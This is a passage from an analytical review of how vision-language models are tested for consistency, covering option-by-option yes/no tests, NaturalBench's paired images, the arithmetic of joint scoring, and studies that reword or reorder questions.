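A model can fail the joint test by rejecting every option or by accepting too many. Gu and colleagues sorted the yes/no answers into "abstention", where the model accepts no option, "confidence", where it accepts exactly one, and "overconfidence", where it accepts several. Models with a higher VL-LCM generally accepted exactly one option more often and several options less often. The abstention rate fluctuated without a clear pattern. On MMMU and ConBench, where VL-LCM was low, models often accepted several options.

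One MMMU question asks how many chiral centres (a type of asymmetric atom) morphine has. Qwen3.0-VL correctly picked five from the answer options. When asked about each option separately, it answered "yes" to four, five and six. These answers may reflect a general bias towards "yes" as much as confusion about morphine.

The labels can mislead. A model that accepts a single wrong option counts as "confident", even if it picked a different option from the list. The researchers regard abstention as wrong but safe, because a user is less likely to act on an answer the model rejects. But a user who sees only the multiple-choice answer does not know that the model would reject it.

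The same pattern occurs without images. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave several language models text-only questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which removed most lucky guesses. They then asked about each option separately. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 accepted 97.2% of the right options but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones.

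Wang and colleagues concluded that models may choose whichever option seems least wrong, without treating the rest as false. In a further test, they replaced the right option with "None of the above". The same model chose that option only 22.6% of the time, though it had answered all the original questions correctly. These tests used no images, so the contradictions in VQA could come from the language model that the vision-language model is built on, rather than from a failure of vision.

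Keeping a right answer appears to be easier than rejecting the wrong ones. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took open-ended questions that models had answered correctly and asked them again in yes/no and multiple-choice form. On GQA, which asks about everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V lost more than 15% of their right answers, well below the minimum of 54% for MMMU. The comparison is loose because GQA's questions are simpler, but *Tinted Frames* also did not ask models to judge every wrong option.

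### Finding correct answers without an answer key

Gu and colleagues propose using VL-LCM to rank models and pick out reliable answers when there is no answer key. To support this, they compare it with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and joint accuracy, which does require a key. The two had correlations of .84 to .97 across the six sets of questions. This is weaker support than it seems, because joint accuracy and VL-LCM both come from the same yes/no answers and the same formula, so a high correlation was likely from the start.

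They also computed VL-LCM for three models on the MMMU test set, which has more than 9,000 questions and no public answers. The models ranked in the same order as on the validation set. From validation to test, Gemma 3 went from .12 to .11, InternVL-3.5 from .34 to .38 and Qwen3.0-VL from .40 to .50. Results for single disciplines varied much more between the two sets. Qwen3.0-VL rose from .23 to .58 in business and fell from .62 to .45 in art and design, so a ranking based on a few hundred questions in one field could be unreliable.

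The researchers kept individual answers for which both the multiple-choice probability and the joint yes/no score were above .5. When a model's average VL-LCM on a benchmark was above .3, generally more than 80% of the answers kept were correct. How useful this is depends on how accurate the model already was. InternVL-3.0 was right on 93% of the COCO questions, so even a random selection of its answers would pass 80%. The method would be most useful on hard tasks, but there is little evidence about those. Only two of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark with a VL-LCM above .3 are on MMMU. The models in those two, InternVL-3.5 and Qwen3.0-VL, had accuracies of 57.7% and 54.9%, so 80% would be a large improvement.

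### Confidence and consistency in one number

VL-LCM rises with a model's confidence as well as its consistency. Suppose a model choosing from the list gives "three" a probability of .40 and each other number .20. When asked about each number separately, it gives "three" a probability of .55 and each other number .45. Its answers are consistent, since it picks "three", accepts it and rejects the rest. But its joint score is .55, so its VL-LCM is √(.40 × .55), or .47. The model in the table of oranges contradicted itself by accepting both three and four, yet had a higher VL-LCM of .56. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unsure, that it contradicts itself, or both.

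It is also unclear where the probabilities come from. The formulas suggest that the researchers read them from the model's calculations, but the yes/no prompt for MMMU includes an instruction to reply yes or no and then give the probability that this is correct. Most of the yes/no probabilities in the published examples are round numbers such as .05 or .95, so the models probably wrote them in their replies. The multiple-choice scores in the MMMU examples are all 0 or 1, which makes VL-LCM the square root of the joint score for the option the model picked.

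Models that reach the same verdicts with different probabilities then get different scores. InternVL-3.5 contradicted itself on the morphine question by picking the right answer but rejecting all four options when they were tested separately. It gave one option a probability of 0 and the others .05, and the formula gives it a VL-LCM of .47. Qwen3.0-VL contradicted itself in the same way on a question about growths on a mountain papaya, but it gave all four options a probability of exactly 0, so its VL-LCM is 0.

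The request for a probability is also ambiguous, because a model could give the probability that the option is right or the probability that its own reply is right. In the second case, a confident "no" comes with a high number, which software could mistake for a confident "yes". Something like this may have happened with Qwen2.5-VL. It correctly picked "biotic" as the cause of the growths on the papaya, but its recorded score was .99 for both "confused" and "normal", which make little sense as causes. If such cases are common, some of the recorded contradictions come from misread replies.

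### Differences between the prompts

For MMMU, ConBench and NegBench, Gu and colleagues used each benchmark's official prompt for the multiple-choice questions and their own adaptation of it for the yes/no questions. MMMU's official prompt tells the model to answer directly with a letter, but the yes/no prompt has no such instruction. Running times suggest that some models wrote much more in response to the yes/no prompt. Gemma 3 took 3.4 seconds on average for a multiple-choice question and 217 seconds for the matching yes/no questions. The time rose from 1.3 to 32 seconds for InternVL-3.5, but only from 0.35 to 1.8 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL, which is about what several short answers would take.

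Gemma 3 and InternVL-3.5 probably wrote out their reasoning in one format and answered immediately in the other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the question format. Writing out its reasoning does not seem to have helped Gemma 3 much, as its joint accuracy was only 10.6%.

Even trivial changes to a prompt can matter. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five benchmarks with 48 versions of the same multiple-choice prompt. The versions differed only in the option labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after the label and the separator between options. The researchers also systematically changed the order of the options so that a preference for one position could not explain the results.

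On one benchmark of fine visual detail, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% depending on the version of the question. In the worst case found, a model's accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between two versions. Part of the problem was traced to the way software splits text into tokens. A label such as "(A" can become a single token, so the letter the model is supposed to output never appears as its own token in the question.

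Differences of the usual size could not produce a gap of 30 or 40 points between accuracy and joint accuracy, but they make small differences between models hard to interpret. Repeating both halves of the option test with several neutral versions of each prompt would show how much the answers vary when the format stays the same. Only contradictions beyond that level would count as effects of the format.

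### Questions without one clearly right option

The Silk Road question in MMMU-Pro is not the only one with more than one defensible option. The appendix by Yue and colleagues contains other MMMU questions that fit the option test badly:

- A medical question shows an image of a newborn born after term and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The yes/no prompt repeats the question, so the words "most likely" remain, but the model no longer sees the competing diagnoses. One that seems most likely by itself may look worse next to a better one.
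- A chemistry question asks which drawings of molecules are wrong. The right option is "(a) and (d)", and another option is "(a)". Drawing (a) is indeed wrong, so a model could accept both options without believing anything false.
- Another chemistry question has "None of the above" as its last option, which means nothing when there is no list above it.

Wang and colleagues left options like "None of the above" out of their yes/no questions. Gu and colleagues apparently kept them, since their total of 847 is about the full number of multiple-choice questions in the validation set. They acknowledge that natural language does not always allow a strict yes or no, but they report their MMMU results by discipline rather than question type, so readers can't tell how many contradictions come from questions with such options. The NegBench results don't have this problem and show a smaller but still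 substantial gap.

### Larger models

None of the eleven models was at the frontier when the study appeared, and all are far less accurate on MMMU than current leading models. In both families with four generations, the newest version had the highest joint accuracy on MMMU. Qwen-VL improved with every release, from 3.5% to 11.5%, 14.5% and 22.9%. InternVL fell from 18.0% to 12.5% before rising to 26.5%. However, InternVL-3.5 declined on ConBench, so neither trend may hold for much stronger systems.

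Wang and colleagues' text-only experiments included OpenAI's GPT-4o, a frontier model at the time. On the MMLU questions that it always answered correctly, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right options and rejected 73.0% of the wrong ones. On medical questions, it accepted 88.7% and rejected 80.2%. The older GPT-3.5 rejected fewer wrong options, 68.5% on MMLU and 69.9% on medical questions. Size alone did not help in the LLaMA 3 family, where the 8-billion-parameter model rejected 43.7% of the wrong options on MMLU and the 70-billion-parameter model rejected 41.7%.

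## Paired images and questions, and the arithmetic of joint scoring

The option test keeps the photograph fixed and varies the question. Paired tests also vary the photograph, to check whether a model's answer changes with it. Joint accuracy on these tests is far lower than ordinary accuracy, but part of that drop would occur even if a model's mistakes were random.

### Balanced pairs before NaturalBench

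In the original VQA dataset from 2015, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the images, so they rarely asked about something, such as a clock tower, that wasn't there.

In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) tested models on yes/no questions about pairs of clipart scenes. They paid people to change each scene just enough to reverse the answer, for example by moving the sun out from behind a cloud. A model passed only if it answered correctly for both scenes. A model given only the question scored 66% on single questions, helped by a scoring rule that gave partial credit where people disagreed. It scored zero on pairs because it gave the same answer for both scenes. The best model that used the images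 scored 74.7% on single questions and 34.7% on pairs.

*Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) adopted the same measure and pointed out that a model is still given each scene separately. The model therefore can't raise its score by using the fact that the two answers must be opposites.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to photographs and to questions of every type. Photographs are harder to edit than clipart, so workers chose from 24 similar photographs one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question about the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

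The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph, since it is hard to find, for example, a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9%, the majority answer for the new photograph was the same as for the old one. The pairs still exposed a large problem in one leading model of the time. Trained on the original dataset, it had an accuracy of about 50% on the balanced questions, but it answered both halves of a pair correctly only 13.5% of the time and gave identical answers to both halves 59.9% of the time. After training on balanced data, it got 17.7% of the pairs right and gave identical answers to 49.4%.

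### How NaturalBench is built

*NaturalBench* uses other models for much of this search. It starts with Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and uses CLIP to score how well each caption fits each photograph. Given two photographs and their two captions, CLIP has confused the pair if it scores either incorrect match above either correct one.

The developers looked for pairs that confused both CLIP and a second model, BLIP-2, and kept about 2,000. Annotators discarded around 800 of these because one caption could describe both photographs. ChatGPT then received the captions of each remaining pair, without the photographs, and wrote two questions. The answer to the first had to be "yes" for caption 1 and "no" for caption 2, and the answers to the second had to be the reverse. Multiple-choice questions followed the same pattern with options A and B.

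ChatGPT worked only from captions, so some of its questions did not work with the actual photographs. For example, it asked whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, and the answer was yes for both photographs. Two annotators therefore answered every question about every image, with "unanswerable" as a third choice, and the developers kept only items on which both agreed on the correct answer. They repeated the process with DOCCI, a collection with much longer captions. The English benchmark has 7,600 image-question pairs in 1,900 groups of four.

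Group accuracy on NaturalBench depends heavily on the use of photographs that are easy to confuse. When the developers paired Flickr30K photographs at random instead, GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 38.3% to 72.5%, and that of one version of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, rose from 15.9% to 86.0%. NaturalBench scores therefore measure how well models handle pairs chosen for being hard to tell apart, and give little indication of how often models confuse two ordinary photographs.

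The selection may also disadvantage some models more than others. The developers did not target any particular VQA model, but many of the models they tested, including LLaVA-NeXT, use a version of CLIP to process images. Pairs that confuse one version of CLIP may well confuse another.

### Four scores from four answers

The bowls of oranges fit this format. One photograph shows three oranges and the other four, and a model answers two questions about each:

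| | "Exactly three oranges?" | "Exactly four oranges?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with three | yes (right) | no (right) |
| Photograph with four | yes (wrong) | yes (right) |

NaturalBench scores such answers in four ways:

- Accuracy is the share of single answers that are right, here three out of four.
- Question accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly for both images. Here it is one out of two, because only "Exactly four oranges?" passes.
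- Image accuracy is the share of images for which the model answers both questions correctly. This is also one out of two, because only the photograph with three oranges passes.
- Group accuracy is the share of groups in which all four answers are right. This group fails.

A model that always answers "yes" gets two of the four answers right and fails the group. A model that ignores the photographs also fails, because the correct answer to each question is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other. So does a model that responds to the photograph but ignores the question, because the two questions have opposite answers for each photograph. With only one question, as in VQA v2, such a model could pass by answering "yes" to one photograph and "no" to the other.

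Someone who answers every question by coin toss passes one group in sixteen on average, or 6.25%. Gu and colleagues give the chance level as 12.5%, which appears to be a mistake.

The term "group accuracy" has no standard meaning. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) uses it for the average share of correct answers within a group, so a model gets partial credit for a group when only some of its answers are correct. Scores on the study's stricter version, which requires every answer in a group to be correct, range from 1.15% to 33.33%.

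The two "yes" answers about the second photograph contradict each other, but most NaturalBench questions don't conflict in this way. In one group, the questions are whether everyone in a picture is clearly focused on shopping and whether someone seems to be reaching for an item on a high shelf. Both could be true of the same picture, so a model that answers "yes" to both is mistaken but has not contradicted itself.

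### Results for people and models

The June 2025 version of *NaturalBench* covers 55 models. A separate group of three people also took the test. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
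| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |

According to the text above the published table, o3 is 30% behind humans, but the gap in the table is 37.0 points. The 30% is probably left over from an earlier version. All these models now have much stronger successors, but the table is still useful for working out how accuracy and joint accuracy are related.

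Scores again differed by question format. On the DOCCI photographs, o3 had a group accuracy of 65.2% on multiple-choice questions and 54.2% on yes/no questions. One version of the older model InstructBLIP did better on yes/no questions, with 18.6% compared with 2.5% on multiple-choice. Both formats offer two possible answers, so guessing cannot account for these differences. However, the two formats used different questions, and one set may have been easier.

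### What accuracy alone predicts

If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four answers in a group right with probability *p*⁴. For o3, that is 0.861⁴, or 55.0%. The predictions and limits below are calculated from the published accuracies and do not appear in *NaturalBench*.

| | Actual group accuracy | Predicted (*p*⁴) | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
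|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 44.4 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3 | 47.9 | 32.8 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 44.3 | 26.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 36.9 | 40.8 | 19.6 | 79.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.8 | 22.5 | 0 | 68.9 |

Group accuracy is highest when the mistakes fill whole groups, so that every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. Group accuracy then equals accuracy, *p*. It is lowest when each mistake falls in a different group. o3 gets 13.9% of its answers wrong, which is about 56 mistakes per 100 groups of four. If no two fall in the same group, only about 44 groups are entirely right. In general, group accuracy lies between 4*p* − 3, or zero if that is negative, and *p*.

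The two strongest models are within a point of the prediction. With 1,900 groups, chance alone can move group accuracy by about two points in either direction, which is enough to explain these differences. o3's fall from 86% on single questions to 55% on groups is what one would expect if it got each answer wrong 14% of the time, independently, and had to get all four right.

Weaker models pass fewer groups than their accuracy predicts. GPT-4o falls short by nearly 5 points, and LLaVA-1.5 by nearly 8, about a third of its predicted score. The smallest version of BLIP-2 answered 56.2% of single questions correctly, which predicts a group score of 10.0%, but it passed only 2.1% of the groups, fewer than random guessing would.

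### Why a match with the prediction does not prove coherence

Several effects can cancel each other out, so o3's scores don't show that its mistakes are independent or that its error rate is its only problem.

Groups differ in difficulty, and this alone should raise group accuracy above *p*⁴. Suppose a model always answers correctly in half of the groups and is right 72.2% of the time in the other half. Its overall accuracy is 86.1%, the same as o3's. Even if its mistakes within the hard groups are independent, it passes all the easy groups and 27.2% of the hard ones, so its group accuracy is 63.6%. A model that only matches *p*⁴ on questions of varying difficulty must therefore have some other tendency that lowers its score.

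If a model consistently misreads a picture, its errors should also cluster by image. A model that sees four oranges where there are three answers both questions about that photograph wrongly. The two mistakes then affect one image instead of two, which should raise image accuracy above *p*². For o3, *p*² is 74.1% and image accuracy is 75.0%. For GPT-4o, the figures are 66.6% and 66.4%. These results show little clustering, although NaturalBench questions often concern different details, so a model that misreads one detail can still answer the other question correctly.

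The main effect in the other direction comes from models giving the same answer for both images. Each question has two possible answers, and the right one differs between the images, so a model that repeats its answer gets exactly one right. If every reply counted as one of the two answers, we can calculate how often each model repeated itself from its accuracy and question accuracy.

| | Right for both images (%) | Same answer for both (%) | Wrong for both (%) | Same answer expected if errors were independent (%) |
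|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.4 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5 | 31.4 | 1.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 34.4 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.6 | 58.6 | 1.8 | 42.9 |

(The same calculation fails for the human figures. An accuracy of 97.5% implies a question accuracy of at least 95.0%, and the published figure is 94.6%, so the two cannot come from exactly the same set of answers.)

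LLaVA-1.5 gave both images the same answer on 58.6% of the questions, much more often than it would if its mistakes were independent. When its two answers differed, they were the right way round about 96% of the time, compared with about 98% for o3 and GPT-4o. The models fail by repeating an answer when it should change, and hardly ever by mixing up the two images.

Having to answer both questions in a group correctly also explains nearly all of LLaVA-1.5's shortfall. If the model's results on the two questions were independent, its group accuracy would be the square of its question accuracy, or 15.7%. The actual figure is 14.8%. For o3, the square is 53.9%, slightly below the actual 55.1%.

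*NaturalBench* attributes the repetition largely to response bias, such as a preference for "yes" or for option B, and reports that adjusting the threshold between the two answers raised scores sharply. A model could also repeat an answer because it cannot distinguish two very similar photographs.

Gu and colleagues' results suggest that the similarity of the images matters. On NaturalBench, all eleven of their models have a group accuracy roughly 4 to 9 points below *p*⁴. On NatConBench, which pairs questions drawn at random from the same category, ten of the eleven are above it. For example, Qwen2.5-VL has a group accuracy of 33.6% on NaturalBench, where *p*⁴ is 38.4%, and 47.6% on NatConBench, where *p*⁴ is 43.5%. The exception is InternVL-3.5, which has a group accuracy of 20.1% on NatConBench, where its *p*⁴ is 27.9%.

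NatConBench mixes easy perception questions with much harder knowledge questions, and this variation raises joint accuracy relative to the prediction. Any wrong entries in its automatically generated answer key would have a similar effect, because even a perfect model would fail the same groups every time. The same models can therefore fall short of the prediction on one benchmark and exceed it on another, depending on how each benchmark forms its groups.

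### The same arithmetic on MMMU

The joint scores on MMMU also require several right answers at once. InternVL-3.5 had the highest, 26.5%, which is about the chance of getting four independent yes/no verdicts all right if each has a 72% chance of being right. Gu and colleagues do not report accuracy on single verdicts, so we can't tell from their results whether this was the actual rate. It could have been somewhat lower, because their pass mark is more lenient than four right verdicts.

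A rate of 72% would make the drop to the joint score look smaller, but that rate would still be poor, since a model that always answers "no" gets 75%. The lowest joint score, 3.5% for Qwen-VL-7B-Chat, is below the 6.25% that random guessing would give on four-option questions.

Results are better on the COCO questions in NegBench, where InternVL-3.0 had a joint accuracy of 54.1%. If mistakes were independent, this would correspond to about 86% accuracy on single verdicts. A user who asked this model one yes/no question would then have perhaps a 14% chance of getting a wrong answer, not 46%.

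The model still contradicted at least 42% of its right choices, and a user who relied on one of those answers and then checked the alternatives would find the conflict. The calculation only shows that a moderate error rate can produce many contradictions when one wrong verdict out of four is enough to create one. It cannot explain why the model makes those errors on questions whose answer it has just picked from a list.

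### Models that change places

If joint accuracy depended only on accuracy, the more accurate of two models would always have the higher joint accuracy, since *p*⁴ rises with *p*. When the less accurate model has the higher joint accuracy, and the difference is too large to be chance, something other than accuracy must explain it.

On MMMU, LLaVA-1.6 is far behind InternVL-3.0 on accuracy but ahead of it on joint accuracy. The first score comes from choosing an answer from a list, and the second from judging each option yes or no. The reversal shows that accuracy in the first format is a poor guide to accuracy in the second. It does not show that either model's yes/no mistakes are spread in an unusual way, because InternVL-3.0 may just have made more of them.

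On NaturalBench, accuracy and group accuracy are computed from the same answers, so a reversal in ranking would have to come from how the mistakes are distributed. The models mostly keep their order, and the exceptions are small. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 has an accuracy of 75.3% and a group accuracy of 23.1%, while the smaller Llama 3.2 model has 75.1% and 26.8%. By the calculation above, InternVL also repeats its answers a little less often, on 46.0% of the questions compared with 46.8% for Llama. Repetition therefore cannot explain the reversal, so Llama's failed questions must be concentrated in fewer groups.

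The random pairs produced a much larger reversal. GPT-4o scored 38.3% on confusable photographs, compared with 15.9% for LLaVA-NeXT, but on random ones it scored 72.5%, compared with 86.0%. Single-question accuracy on the random pairs would help to explain this, but *NaturalBench* reports only the group scores. GPT-4o may have answered loosely worded questions by a stricter standard, or its replies may have fitted the expected format less often.

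### Published corrections for chance and accuracy

Several researchers have tried to separate consistency from accuracy, though few have applied their corrections to leading vision-language models. *CARETS* (2022), a VQA test suite of paired questions, reports accuracy, self-consistency and the share of pairs with both answers right. Self-consistency is measured without the answer key, as the share of pairs whose answers match when they should match or differ when they should differ. On the NaturalBench questions, where the answers should differ, o3 would score 74.6% and LLaVA-1.5 41.4%. These scores include pairs with both answers wrong, but the table above shows that such pairs are rare.

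Another approach is to correct for guessing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares the answers that language models generate with their own later judgments, using tests with different numbers of options. Raw agreement rates from such tests are not comparable, because random answers agree half the time on a binary test but only a fifth of the time when there are five options. The study therefore rescales each rate so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement 1:

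corrected rate = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

For o3 on NaturalBench, this correction for guessing turns an accuracy of 86.1% into .72 and a group accuracy of 55.1% into .52. The gap shrinks from 31 points to 20, but most of what remains is still an effect of joint scoring. A model that makes independent mistakes is not guessing, but its score still falls as more answers have to be right at once.

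Removing the effect of accuracy takes a different baseline. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses one to compare the errors of vision models with those of people. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other, will still be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of the items. The study subtracts this expected agreement with a measure called kappa (κ):

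κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

One can treat a model's answers about the first and second image of each NaturalBench question as two observers. Kappa is 0 if their errors are independent, given the two accuracies, and positive if they tend to fail on the same items. For o3, the observed agreement is 74.6% and the expected agreement 76.1%, so kappa is −.06, close to independence. For LLaVA-1.5, observed agreement is 41.4% and expected agreement 57.1%, so kappa is −.37. This negative value means that the model is more likely to get one image wrong when it gets the other right, as expected if it often gives the same answer for both images.

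Accuracy also sets an upper limit on some measures of consistency. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in one form and 70% in another, at least 20% of its answers must differ between the two forms. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), a study of text-only language models, plots this kind of limit next to the measured consistency to show how much of a low score comes from unequal accuracy.

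*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published parallel to the *p*⁴ calculation. It adapts 20 visual tests from a set that psychologists use to measure human abilities, and scores related answers in groups so that guessing rarely earns a pass. In one subtest, GPT-5.5 answered 88.12% of single items correctly. If the eight answers in each group were independent, the model would get all of them right 36.4% of the time, but it passed 50% of the groups. Its mistakes clustered in certain groups, unlike those of LLaVA-1.5 on NaturalBench. The clustering could come from a stable reading of each item or from some items being harder.

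The same arithmetic weakens another conclusion by Huang and colleagues, who tested whether models can tell if two pictures show the same thing. Most models scored between 30% and 60%. The researchers took these middling scores as evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning, since a person should either manage such an easy task almost perfectly or fail it altogether. But each group counts as correct only if all five yes/no answers are right, so random guessing scores 3.13%. If the five answers were independent, group scores of 30% to 60% would correspond to 79% to 90% accuracy on single answers. The students who took the test scored 91.7%, or about 98% per answer. The models are still clearly worse than people at this easy task, but they get most of the individual comparisons right.

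## The same question reworded, negated or shown as an image

NaturalBench changes the photograph so that the right answer changes too. Other researchers keep the content fixed and change how they ask about it. They ask a second question whose answer follows from the first, reword the question, reorder the options, add a "not" or turn the text into an image. The results depend partly on whether the new version is equivalent to the original, because rewording can make a question harder or slightly change its meaning.

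### Questions that follow from an earlier answer

Hudson and Manning (2019) introduced an early measure of consistency in *GQA*. For each question a model answered correctly, they found the other questions whose answers follow from that one and calculated how many of these the model also got right. Because the first answer is correct and determines the others, any wrong answer to those questions contradicts it. For example, a model that has called an apple red should not call it green in reply to another question.

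HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Gqa Test2019*, a copy of the leaderboard, lists human accuracy as 89.3% and consistency as 98.4%. People rarely missed a question whose answer followed from one they had got right. Implied questions may simply be easier, since confirming that an apple is red takes less than naming its colour.

Ray and colleagues built the software-generated half of their dataset, ConVQA, from lists of the objects, properties and relations in each image. A white cup yields a set of questions such as "Is the cup white?", "Is the cup black?" and "What color is the cup?" Their model answered 70.3% of these questions correctly and got every question right in 36.3% of the sets. Sets in the full collection average 3.4 questions, so if mistakes were independent, the model would get about 30% of sets entirely right. It did a little better than that, as it did on the human-written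 sets. Ray and colleagues tested only one standard model, so their results can't show whether equally accurate models differ in consistency.

Tascon-Morales and colleagues used an existing collection of reasoning questions with simpler sub-questions. They labelled the logical relations in 2,500 pairs by hand and trained a language model to label the rest. It was about 79% accurate, so a fair number of the relations are probably wrong. They tested two models from the late 2010s. BAN had an accuracy of 67.1%, and its answers were consistent with 69.5% of the implications. For LXMERT, the figures were 75.1% and 76.2%.

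Their definition of a contradiction does not depend on correctness, but they built the statements from the annotated right answers, so each contradiction they counted combines one right answer with one wrong one. If mistakes were independent and equally common on both questions, BAN would have violated about 22% of the implications and LXMERT 19%. The models actually violated 31% and 24%. So contradictions were more common than ordinary error would explain, unless the implied questions were harder.

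The researchers also tried to fix LXMERT's contradictions by reversing its answer to the second question in each inconsistent pair. Consistency rose to 87.6%, but accuracy fell to 65.8%, because the original answer was often correct.

### Rewording the question or altering the image

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024), in *MM-R3*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini, on three kinds of change:

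- GPT-3.5 rewrote long questions from two existing datasets in different words, which produced 3,516 reworded questions about 760 images.
- Software redrew 1,332 photographs of places in four styles, such as a mosaic, and the models described each place.
- Software hid an object in each of 1,500 photographs in three ways, with lines, a shape or a colour, and the models named the hidden object.

Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so the researchers counted two answers as consistent if a software-generated similarity score was above 0.7. They also asked each unchanged question four times to measure how much the answers vary by chance. GPT-4o's answers were consistent 85.4% of the time when the question stayed the same and 60.9% when it was reworded. BLIP-2, which ran without randomness, fell from 100% to 48.2%.

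Some of the inconsistency comes from the rewordings themselves. All nine models were less accurate on them than on the originals, by 1.8 to 15.7 points. If only the wording had changed, gains and losses should roughly cancel out. The new questions may have been harder, or some models may have seen the originals in training. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 the answer and asked for questions with that answer, but questions with the same answer can have different meanings. In one published example, the original question is how many organisations do not *plan* to use social media to screen employees, and a rewording also includes those that do not *currently* use it.

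People judged 93% of a sample of 300 rewordings to be equivalent to the original. If faulty rewordings are spread at random, about 86% of the pairs contain none, so a perfect model should score at least that. GPT-4o scored 60.9%, well below that level.

The hidden objects provide one of the few direct comparisons with people. On 100 of these examples, people had an accuracy of 66.0% and a consistency of 95.0%. Gemini, the most accurate model, had an accuracy of 55.3% but a consistency of only 45.2%, because its guess often changed with the kind of mask. The human consistency figure could be slightly too high if the same person saw all three versions and remembered the earlier answers.

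*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports tests of four models that answer questions about microscope slides of human tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on the models' accuracy, but it changed their answers to 8–23% of the questions. The models must have gained about as many right answers as they lost, so a tester who compared only accuracy scores would miss these changes.

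Models are more consistent on very simple questions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight ways of asking for an object's colour. Across three models, the result matched the plainest wording's result 93.9% of the time on average, and all eight wordings gave the same result 81.7% of the time. A larger model, InternVL-26B, averaged 80%. Its success rate fell most when the question began with "Can you tell me" or became an instruction to describe the colour.

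Some medical models may be even more consistent. According to *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma-4B reversed its yes/no answer in only 0.16% of pairs of reworded questions from a chest X-ray dataset. In one of the reversals listed in *PSF-Med* (2026), which introduced that dataset, the model contradicted itself by answering "no" when asked whether the lung was hyperinflated and "yes" when asked whether the X-ray showed signs of hyperinflation.

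Other examples are less clear. One treats "collapsed lung" as another name for a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Another treats "lung collapse" as another name for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. These are different conditions, so a model that changes its answer may have taken the new wording to mean the other condition.

### Changing the options or the format

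Reordering the answer options almost never affects a question's meaning, so it is the safest change. In *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2026) gave two older models every order of the options for 4,203 school science questions. The models were a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters and MM-CoT, a much smaller model that writes out its reasoning first. Both were about 91% accurate. LLaVA kept its original answer 89.1% of the time and MM-CoT 94.1%. When the researchers instead used five rewordings of each question, which they checked by hand, LLaVA kept its answer 87.5% of the time and MM-CoT 91.8%.

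On questions where the order affected the answer, LLaVA was still right 51.4% of the time and MM-CoT 45.7%. These unstable right answers count fully towards ordinary accuracy. LLaVA also changed its answer on some of the many questions that have no image, so the problem isn't purely visual.

*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) paired each question with three different sets of four options, each containing one right option, and counted the question as passed only if the model chose correctly all three times. In the counting category, the right answer is always the same number in different words, such as "3" and "there are 3". LLaVA 1.6 fell from 45.2% on one set to 11.6% on all three, the largest drop in that category. It would have scored 9.2% if its mistakes on each set were independent. Gemini Flash fell from 57.2% to 36.4%, far above the 18.7% expected from independent mistakes. People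 answered 92% of the counting questions correctly with one set of options, but Sterz and colleagues report no human result for all three.

In most other categories, the correct options describe different facts. One set may give a spoon's position relative to a plate, and another its position relative to a cup. A model can get one right and the other wrong without contradicting itself, so only the counting results are direct evidence about consistency.

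Measured consistency also depends on how the software collects the answers. On questions about different cultures, the open model Idefics2 was about 84% accurate with a single set of options, whether it wrote out its answer or the software compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. But it answered 51.7% of the questions correctly with all three sets when it wrote its answers, compared with 83.1% when the software used the probabilities. When the researchers required answers in JSON, a structured data format, Idefics2 scored zero in every category. This was clearly a performance failure, since the model evidently could not produce the format.

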